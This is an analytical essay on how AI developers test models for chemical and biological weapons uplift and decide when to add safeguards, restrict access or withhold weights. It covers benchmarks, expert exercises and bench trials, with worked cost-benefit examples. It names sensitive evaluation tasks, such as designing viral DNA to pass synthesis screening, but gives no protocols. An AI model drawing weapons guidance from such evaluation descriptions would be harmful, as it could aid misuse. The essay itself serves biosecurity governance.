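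CB-1, which is close to the old threshold, concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background. For models that reach it, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that this commitment applies whatever the company's competitors do. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose expertise the team would otherwise need. Anthropic would then extend ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses and advise governments on how to detect the most worrying threats.

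The policy gives no triggering score for either threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one. It asks developers for a strong argument that their safeguards keep the risk low. This flexibility is useful because a score that seemed demanding one year can be useless the next, as happened with the expert average on VCT. But outsiders can check a decision against a score more easily than they can judge an argument.

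A system card is the report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes at release. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how the company applies the CB-1 threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 line, and 0.58 on VCT. Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold. It applied the safeguards mainly because Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models, which it had "conservatively treated" as crossing CB-1. Sixteen months after the launch of Opus 4, the company was still applying safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

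Comparisons between models become unreliable when their scores are close. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the older version of Anthropic's VCT software (0.59 against 0.56), but lower after an update (0.55 against 0.59). Anthropic sensibly does not consider these differences meaningful. VCT therefore cannot show which of the two models is more helpful, so the judgment about Opus 5 needs other support.

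Anthropic intends to retire a test for the kind of reason Batalis describes. In the test, a model must design viral DNA that would pass the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens, and even the "low concern" level requires all ten. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the grader may reject valid approaches and accept designs that would not work, and it is "increasingly concerned" that the results are a poor guide to whether the designs are biologically viable. A low score on such a test should therefore carry little weight in ruling out danger.

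### What expert exercises add

For CB-2, Anthropic relies much more on people. It asked specialists to develop threat scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

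Such wide disagreement suggests that the rating depends heavily on who uses the model and for what. The exercise measured expert opinion about plans. It supports the claim that these specialists did not find the model as useful as a world-leading colleague, but it is weaker evidence that no team could find it that useful.

Another exercise tested whether AI can make up for missing expertise. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using language models, and had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Their teams scored marginally higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the others, and the best of the other three teams beat one of theirs on every measure.

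Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise together, concluded that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. But all five teams had AI. With no comparison group of similar biologists working without it, nobody can tell how much of the gap the model closed and how much the generalists would have closed by reading. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that it helped, but people can easily misjudge what they would have managed without a tool they have just used. With only five teams, one unusually good generalist could also have changed the result.

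The exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had more participants but similar limits. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card. Of the 16 people who worked on a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Since 16 hours is two working days, the graders' estimate implies a speed-up of more than seven times. Yet no report in the exercise had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

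These results can be reconciled because a model can help people write an ambitious plan very quickly even if the plan would probably fail. The time saved is evidence about productivity. Only the feasibility score, which is a forecast of what would happen in practice, bears directly on whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. Adding a group that works without AI would allow researchers to measure the time saved instead of relying on the graders' estimate. Laboratory tests would still be needed to find out whether a plan that scores 3 out of 10 fails.

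Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said what higher number would have changed that decision. He is also not convinced that these methods will catch a dangerous jump in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises a related concern about dependence on human-intensive evaluations. To MCNAIR's knowledge, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Human exercises are slow, use different participants each time and rarely produce a result that another group can repeat. Automated tests avoid these problems, but none yet comes close to measuring whether a team could do without a leading specialist.

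Anthropic has applied some of the stronger safeguards without deciding that a model has crossed CB-2. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called the decision that Mythos 5 fell short "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It restricted access to some research abilities despite that decision, and did the same for Mythos 5.1. The formal threshold therefore matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic may restrict who can use a model that hasn't crossed it.

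The September system card also changes when Anthropic runs uplift trials. In February, Anthropic reserved them for models below the frontier. It may now omit them for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is probably because a trial in February could show whether a weaker model needed ASL-3, while the harder decision now is whether a model reaches CB-2, and only the strongest models come close.

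### OpenAI's "High" threshold

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases such a model. A higher level, "Critical", covers models that would let an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or that could complete the whole process without people.

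Under the framework, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached one of these levels. When a model meets a threshold, people examine the evidence more closely, and may use expert exercises or laboratory studies. The automated score alone does not settle the question. This approach assumes that dangerous models will usually score high, so if a test misses a dangerous ability, the closer examination may not happen.

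OpenAI first applied the High safeguards in July 2025, to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The company said it was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had reasoned very similarly two months earlier, and neither company's reasoning required a calibrated score.

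The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, includes newer kinds of evidence. Turner quotes OpenAI's account of Bio-Probe, a test based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads a description of an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The answers come from real experiments, and the model is unlikely to have seen them during training because they were unpublished.

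Bio-Probe therefore measures how well a model predicts the results of laboratory work, which could help a scientist choose what to try. It supports no direct claim about novices, who also need to carry out the experiment. It also has only 21 hypotheses. If a perfectly calibrated model gave each one a 70% probability, usually between 11 and 18 would prove correct. A badly calibrated model could easily get a result in that range.

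In EUREKA-Bench, another exploratory test, a model must invent methods for making predictions in computational biology. OpenAI scores each method separately for accuracy, which can be checked against data the model has not seen, and for novelty, which depends on a grader's judgment. It treats the two scores together as a proxy for scientific creativity that might open up unexpected routes to harm. The scores are two inferences away from showing a threat, since a model could be inventive with data but poor at laboratory biology.

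OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw dangerous ideas from a version of the model without safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacks specialised knowledge. They reported that GPT-6.2 Astra struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. This is evidence about what an unskilled person would get with little effort. It is weaker evidence about what an expert would get after weeks of guiding the model, and "Critical" is partly about experts. It also provides little evidence about "High", because a novice following a known method does not need a novel idea.

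Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench are useful additions, but both are exploratory. To use either as a trigger, OpenAI would have to decide in advance which score should prompt a closer look.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. The company runs early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold set below the critical level. The threshold is meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests.

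To set the alert threshold, developers have to make an assumption about how fast models improve. Suppose a score of 80 marks the critical level and scores have never risen by more than 15 points between rounds. An alert at 65 would then give warning in time. An alert at 75 could come too late, because a model might score 70 in one round and 85 in the next. Developers also need some idea of which written score corresponds to the critical level, and no bench trial has established that. If models suddenly become much more helpful at the bench at a score of 60, an alert at 65 would give no warning.

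Anthropic's experience suggests that such margins are hard to set. Its first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold safety buffer for growth in model scale. In a review of its compliance a year later, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. The company had relied on rough predictions because its methods could not produce confident ones. It also found that some evaluations had omitted basic techniques for getting better answers, such as giving the model several attempts. Omitting these techniques understates what the model can already do, so the real safety margin is smaller than the measured one.

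Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's alert threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. The company took precautions even though it had not concluded that the model had reached the critical level. An alert therefore means only that a model may be getting close to that level and deserves closer study. It would be a mistake to treat an alert as proof of danger, or to dismiss it because no bench trial has found any.

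### Fixed lines and comparisons with public models

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses test scores to judge whether models have crossed "yellow lines", which are early warnings, or "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. The biological tests include BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one in the red zone should be suspended. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone, and called for more detailed study of the threats before drawing firmer conclusions.

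Both tests use planted errors, which is almost exactly the case Batalis warns about. Developers need another test to find out whether a model that crosses a threshold can help a beginner whose cells have died. ProtocolQA's original multiple-choice format is even less like real troubleshooting, because a user with a failed experiment usually has no list of answers to choose from. Batalis compares naming the capital of Laos from memory with choosing Vientiane from a list of four cities.

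A fixed threshold still has advantages, because everyone can see in advance which score triggers action, and a developer cannot quietly move the threshold after seeing an inconvenient result. But the choice of threshold needs a justification, and matching the average expert is a weak one, since uplift might become dangerous well below or well above that level. The laboratory's cautious conclusion is therefore easier to defend than a rule that would suspend a model on its ProtocolQA score alone.

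Meta instead compared Code World Model, the coding model described earlier, with models that were already public. Code World Model scored 17.7% on BioLP-bench, below the 25.0% scored by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Meta concluded that releasing its model would not add to the risks already present, and published the weights.

The BioLP-bench comparison supports the claim that Code World Model was not the best freely available model at finding planted errors. To conclude from this that the model adds no risk, Meta has to assume that the lower-scoring model would also give users less help in the lab, including in ways the test does not cover. Meta does not have to know how much help either model gives.

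Anthropic makes the same assumption about order when it compares a new model with Opus 4, but for the opposite purpose. Anthropic adds safeguards when a model is at least as capable as one that might be dangerous, while Meta releases a model without safeguards when it is no more capable than one that anybody can already download. If the order is wrong, Anthropic's rule can lead to a false alarm or a missed danger, depending on the direction of the error. An error in Meta's rule matters mainly when it leads to a missed danger, because Meta's own model is more helpful than its score suggests.

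Comparing two models can cancel out errors that affect both equally, such as a test that understates each score by ten points. It does not correct for testers working harder to get good answers from one model than from the other. A developer that wants to release its own model has a reason to be satisfied with a low score, so it should put at least as much effort into testing its own model as the rival's. Both companies published weights that users can train further, so a fair comparison would also include versions with extra training in biology, because the model that scored lower before training could score higher afterwards.

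Relative rules can also let small increases add up unnoticed. If each new open model scores four points higher than the last, the fifth is only four points above its predecessor but 20 above the best model available before the first. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids this drift by measuring help to novices against the tools available in 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic similarly suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But a fixed reference year exaggerates the effect of withholding any one model, because a would-be attacker in 2026 can use everything released since. A developer could report both comparisons to show how much help AI now gives and how much its own release would add.

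## Matching the evidence required to the safeguard

A developer that can no longer rely on a low written score can choose among safeguards of varying strength. It can prepare safeguards without switching them on, filter a narrow range of dangerous biology, restrict who may use the model, hold back the release, or withhold the weights permanently. Some of these take a few engineers' time and others deprive every user of the model, so it makes little sense to demand the same evidence for all of them.

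| Action | Main cost | How easy to reverse | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare safeguards | Engineers' time | Very easy | Written scores close to the level where they stop being reassuring |
| Filter dangerous biology | Refusals of some harmless questions | Easy | Lost reassurance |
| Restrict access | Vetting, and research that unvetted scientists cannot do | Fairly easy, but the lost research stays lost | A calibrated probability of danger |
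| Withhold the release | Every user goes without the model | Easy to end, but the lost months are gone | A high calibrated probability, preferably backed by a bench trial |
| Withhold the weights for good | Outsiders cannot inspect or adapt the model | Easy, whereas publication is irreversible | Lost reassurance to withhold them for now, a bench trial to rule out ever publishing |

Under the cost rule, an action is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the burden it adds. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards would do 1,000 units of harm, and the developer adds one measure at a time:

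| Measure added | Extra harm prevented | Extra burden | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 80% | 1 | 0.13% |
| Restricted access | 10% | 5 | 5% |
| Withheld release | 9% | 40 | 44% |

A developer that cannot rule out danger will usually put the probability of danger well above 0.13%, so it can add the filter without a more exact estimate. Before restricting access, it needs to distinguish a 2% chance from a 10% chance, which requires calibration. A written score will seldom raise the probability to 44%. In the earlier worked example, a flag raised it only from 2% to 4.6%, which is enough to justify the filter but just short of the level that would justify restricting access.

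The order of the measures is more reliable than these invented percentages. If the potential harm were 100 times as large, every threshold would be 100 times lower, and a 0.44% chance of danger would justify withholding the release.

A filter places little burden on users only if it is narrow. According to bede.im, Claude's filters were erratic even within a single model release. In the same week, Claude Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. A developer that switches on a filter because it is no longer reassured about a model's risk should therefore measure how often the filter blocks harmless work. If the burden is five units instead of one, the probability required to justify the filter rises to 0.63%.

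Justifying restricted access also requires separate estimates of uplift for different kinds of user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift by user group and level of expertise instead of extrapolating from one population. Lone individuals mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but they still lack practical skill, which limits them. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment. Insiders can get around verification and monitoring, so vetting would prevent less of the harm they might cause. If most of a model's uplift goes to people who would pass the vetting, restricting access is a poor choice even when the model is dangerous.

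### Righetti's proposals after the Active Site trial

Luca Righetti wrote an essay for METR about what he learned from the Active Site trial. His main practical worry was that a rigorous trial can take many weeks, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. He accepted that a trial for every release is infeasible.

Righetti proposes a separate series of bench trials, about twice a year at first and more often later. Each would test several models together and show whether the written tests still predict anything useful. Developers would keep using the written tests for each model they release between trials. If constant evidence were needed for a time, researchers could recruit participants continuously and observe how their results change as new models appear.

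He argues that money is a smaller obstacle than people assume:

| Source of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|
| Active Site trial | $1.9 million |
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4 million (estimate) |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million |

The comparison is somewhat too favorable to trials, because a developer can rerun a written test on every new model, while each trial needs new participants. Righetti answers that models beat most written tests within months, after which the tests are much less useful for ruling out danger. Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million at the price of the first trial. AI companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials.

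Righetti also says that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. This is true if every participant may use every model, but to compare models, researchers would have to divide the participants among them, making each group smaller and its result less precise. He considers the availability of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, a greater constraint than cost.

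He also proposes that companies build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. He distinguishes when a company should start developing a safeguard from when the safeguard must work reliably. Filters for biological and similar weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for an alarming trial result would have to delay its next release or leave the model unprotected while it built the filters.

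Early use also gives a company time to make its filters less burdensome. The first version of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which screen conversations for dangerous content, required 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), these burdens limited how widely the company could use the system. In the next version, a lightweight probe examines the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing and a much lower refusal rate. A developer needs much less evidence to switch on a safeguard when its burdens are this small.

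Righetti's plan requires release decisions to be at least partly reversible. If a trial finds that a closed model's safeguards are too weak, the developer can tighten them. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says the plan fails if the developer cannot roll back the release, if the stakes are too high between trials, or if the next trial is too far away.

### When a trial is worth waiting for

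A trial can improve a decision only if at least one possible result would change it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new closed model is dangerous. Restricting access would cost legitimate users $10 million over the model's one-year life. If the model is dangerous, the restriction would prevent $150 million of expected harm. Restricting access is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 6.7% (10 divided by 150), so the developer restricts access.

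It then considers a bench trial that would find uplift 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is not. If the trial finds uplift, the probability of danger rises to 64% and the restriction stays. If it finds none, the probability falls to 2.3% and the developer should lift the restriction.

Without the trial, the developer's expected loss is the $10 million cost of the restriction. With an immediate result, there would be a 12.5% chance of keeping the restriction, which adds $1.25 million to the expected loss, and a 2% chance of lifting it from a dangerous model, which adds $3 million. The total is $4.25 million, so the information is worth $5.75 million. Its value depends heavily on what the developer believed beforehand:

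| Probability of danger before the trial | If no uplift is found | If uplift is found | Best choice without a trial | Value of an immediate result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 1.6% | No restriction | $0 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% | No restriction | $0.6 million |
| 10% | 2.3% | 64% | Restrict | $5.75 million |
| 60% | 24% | 96% | Restrict | $0 |

In the top and bottom rows, the developer would do the same thing whatever the trial found. The developer might still learn something useful for later models, but it has no reason to wait for the results before deciding about this one.

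Delay reduces the value of the information further. Active Site's participants started work in late June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results almost eight months later. If the developer in the example waited eight months for an answer, it could use the information for only the last four months of the model's life. Its value would fall from $5.75 million to about $1.9 million, which is what the Active Site trial cost. If the answer came after four months, it would be worth $3.8 million.

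Even a quick trial can be worthless if it is too weak to change the decision. The Active Site trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the trial in the example had the same chance of detecting danger, finding no uplift would reduce the probability of danger from 10% to 7.0%. That is still above the 6.7% threshold, so the restriction would stay whatever the trial found.

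The example also does not justify holding back the whole release until the result arrives. Even a perfect, immediate trial would save only $9 million. If users would lose more than that by going without the model, the developer should release it with restricted access and run the trial in the meantime.

The forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues suggest how much a real trial might change informed opinion. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak was 0.2% after the Active Site result, but 0.7% if a repeat found a fivefold effect and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded. A developer that would restrict access at an outbreak risk of 0.5% should want such a trial, because the result could change its decision. The trial would not affect that decision for a developer that would act at 0.1%, or only at 5%.

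### Why open weights need evidence first

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't meet Righetti's condition. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button", because anyone can copy and redistribute the files indefinitely. The developer can't tighten the safeguards on those copies.

With a closed model, the developer can at least look for misuse, as Anthropic did when it disrupted the five worrying research efforts described earlier. If the people behind them had been running a downloaded model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had no conversations to examine or accounts to close.

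Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. They argue that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Testers can judge a closed model with its monitoring and refusals in place, but for an open model they have to consider what a well-resourced group could get out of it after further training. A single such group can also remove the safeguards and share the modified model with people who could not have removed them themselves.

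Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may publish a green model's weights if the risk from modified versions is also acceptable. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release, and a red one stays unreleased until its developer has reassessed it. If a model turns out to be red after publication, only wider measures remain, such as stronger defences elsewhere in society.

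Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access and offered it through an online service. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The company could reverse every step before publishing the weights, and a bench trial could fit into that period.

Waiting is often worth more when a decision is irreversible. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring $60 million of benefits spread evenly over two years, but would cause $500 million of expected harm if the model is dangerous. As before, the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the trial detects danger 80% of the time, with a 5% false positive rate.

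| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Cost of trial | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $60 million | $50 million | $0 | $10 million |
| Never publish | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait eight months, then publish if the trial finds no uplift | $35 million | $10 million | $1.9 million | $23.1 million |

Waiting for the trial reduces the benefits by $20 million through delay, and by another $5 million because the trial will sometimes find uplift. But it also reduces the expected harm by $40 million. With the closed model, the gain from waiting eight months for the result barely covered the cost of the trial. Here, waiting more than doubles the expected gain from publishing, because publishing now would give up the chance to act on what the trial finds.

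A developer can withhold a model's weights based on lost reassurance alone, since it can still publish them later. It would need much stronger evidence, such as a bench trial that found dangerous uplift, to rule out publication altogether, because that would give up benefits that a closed service cannot fully replace. Tse and colleagues list several, including research on a model's inner workings, use with sensitive data that must stay on the premises, and adaptation to languages that large companies neglect. Even with such evidence, the developer should reconsider if better defences make the same help less dangerous.

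#### The evidence behind a recent open release

In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI released Beam, a large open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares it with 12 other open models. Beam scored 52.0% on the text-only part of VCT, where experts scored 21.1%. It came first on a test about dangerous human pathogens with 61%, but only one percentage point separated the top five models.

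The company also ran a small trial in which people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a competing open model. Nine of the ten plans written with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten written with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one plan accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

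The trial is too limited to support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift. It had no internet-only group, so it did not measure uplift over the internet. With ten people per group, one non-zero score is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. The trial also tested beginners who had one afternoon, so we can infer little from it about trained biologists who have months. Reflection AI acknowledges that the study was small, that its results were not statistically significant, and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. It says its own laboratory trials, for more capable models, are at an early stage.

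The decision to publish rests more on the claim that Beam adds little to what people can already download. The written scores partly support this claim, because Kimi K3 did about as well on the virology tests and better on several others. But Beam's results on one DNA design task were erratic. Its average score of 27.9% ranked eleventh of the 13 models, while its best of three attempts averaged 51.6%, which ranked fifth. Someone who has downloaded the weights can make as many attempts as they like, so the second figure is more relevant. If a later laboratory trial shows that Beam helps people more than Kimi K3 does, Reflection AI can change its next model but can't change the copies of Beam that people have already downloaded.

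For open models, the most durable safeguard has to come even earlier. Tse and colleagues report that models resist harmful retraining much better if developers remove hazardous material from the initial training data, although a user can still supply the missing information. Developers must choose this method before the model exists and can be scored, so they have to rely on the previous model's scores and a forecast of how much the next one will improve.

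### Rules for temporary triggers

A developer that acts on lost reassurance does so because it does not know enough, so it should say in advance how and when it will reconsider. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), asks for much of the necessary information. It asks developers to state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, whether they chose those scores before running the test, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and how long they had to interpret the results before release. A developer could turn these statements into commitments by making the trigger temporary.

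A restriction could have an expiry date, perhaps six months away if bench trials take place twice a year. By then the developer would have to publish a new justification or lift the restriction. An automatic end would be dangerous if a trial was running late, so the rule could allow one extension of fixed length. A filter that imposes little burden could have a longer term than restricted access, because keeping it on by mistake does less harm.

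Before lifting a temporary restriction, a developer should name the largest uplift it would tolerate and require a trial to rule out anything greater. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a trial can produce one by being too small. Suppose 10% of people succeed with or without the model. To have an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of 15 percentage points with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 50 people in each group. Ruling out five points would take about 445 per group. At Active Site's cost per participant, the larger trial would cost about $11 million, though the real figure would probably be lower because many costs are fixed. A developer that sets the limit at five points should check that somebody is willing to pay for the trial, because otherwise the restriction would be permanent in practice.

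**Each model generation needs a new calibration.** The 2025 trial cannot justify lifting a restriction on a model released in late 2026, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change to a model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. A small laboratory check would be enough to show whether an existing calibration curve is badly wrong for the new model. If it is, the developer should stop using the curve to lift restrictions until researchers have rebuilt it.

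**Someone other than the developer should approve lifting a restriction.** A developer should be able to impose a restriction immediately and without outside approval, because a delay could be harmful. But it has a commercial interest in lifting restrictions, so an outside body such as a government AI institute should examine the evidence first. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for details too sensitive to publish, in which an independent body sees the details and provides a statement for the developer's report. The reviewer should also hear from scientists whose work the restriction has blocked, since they know most about how it hinders research.

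Much of this currently depends on the developer's goodwill. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic chose to block the five research efforts without any legal requirement to do so. Özcan and colleagues add that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An expiry rule at one careful company does not stop another company from releasing such a model.

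### The objection that nobody will lift them

Critics can reasonably doubt that temporary safeguards will ever end. An official who lifts a restriction will take the blame if something goes wrong, but is unlikely to lose a job over research that the restriction prevented. A new model may also replace the old one before a trial has cleared it, and the developer can then keep the restriction on the grounds that the new model is more capable. For example, Anthropic said it might remove a precaution it had applied to Claude Opus 4, but that precaution became the reference point for protecting later models.

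The record on filters is more encouraging. Anthropic has kept its filters but made them cheaper to run and less disruptive for biologists. Companies have a reason to reduce refusals, because customers complain about them and can go elsewhere. That pressure is weaker for restricted access, because the people it shuts out may be few and may never have become customers. The objection is therefore a good reason to demand more evidence before restricting access, but not to forgo a narrow filter.

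A developer's willingness to lift a restriction also affects whether it should run a trial at all. In the closed-model example, the trial's whole $5.75 million value came from the chance to lift the restriction after a reassuring result. A developer that would keep the restriction anyway gains nothing from the trial when deciding about that model, and it should count the restriction's cost over many years instead of one. Publishing the rule for lifting the restriction before the trial makes a reassuring result harder to ignore, because outsiders can see that the trial has met the condition.

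A ban on publishing weights should be the hardest safeguard to lift, because published weights can't be recalled. A developer that relaxes a filter too soon can restore it the next day, so a reasonably good trial is enough to justify relaxing one. Before publishing weights, a developer should have results from a trial that tested skilled users as well as novices, using a version of the model with its safeguards removed and further training in biology.
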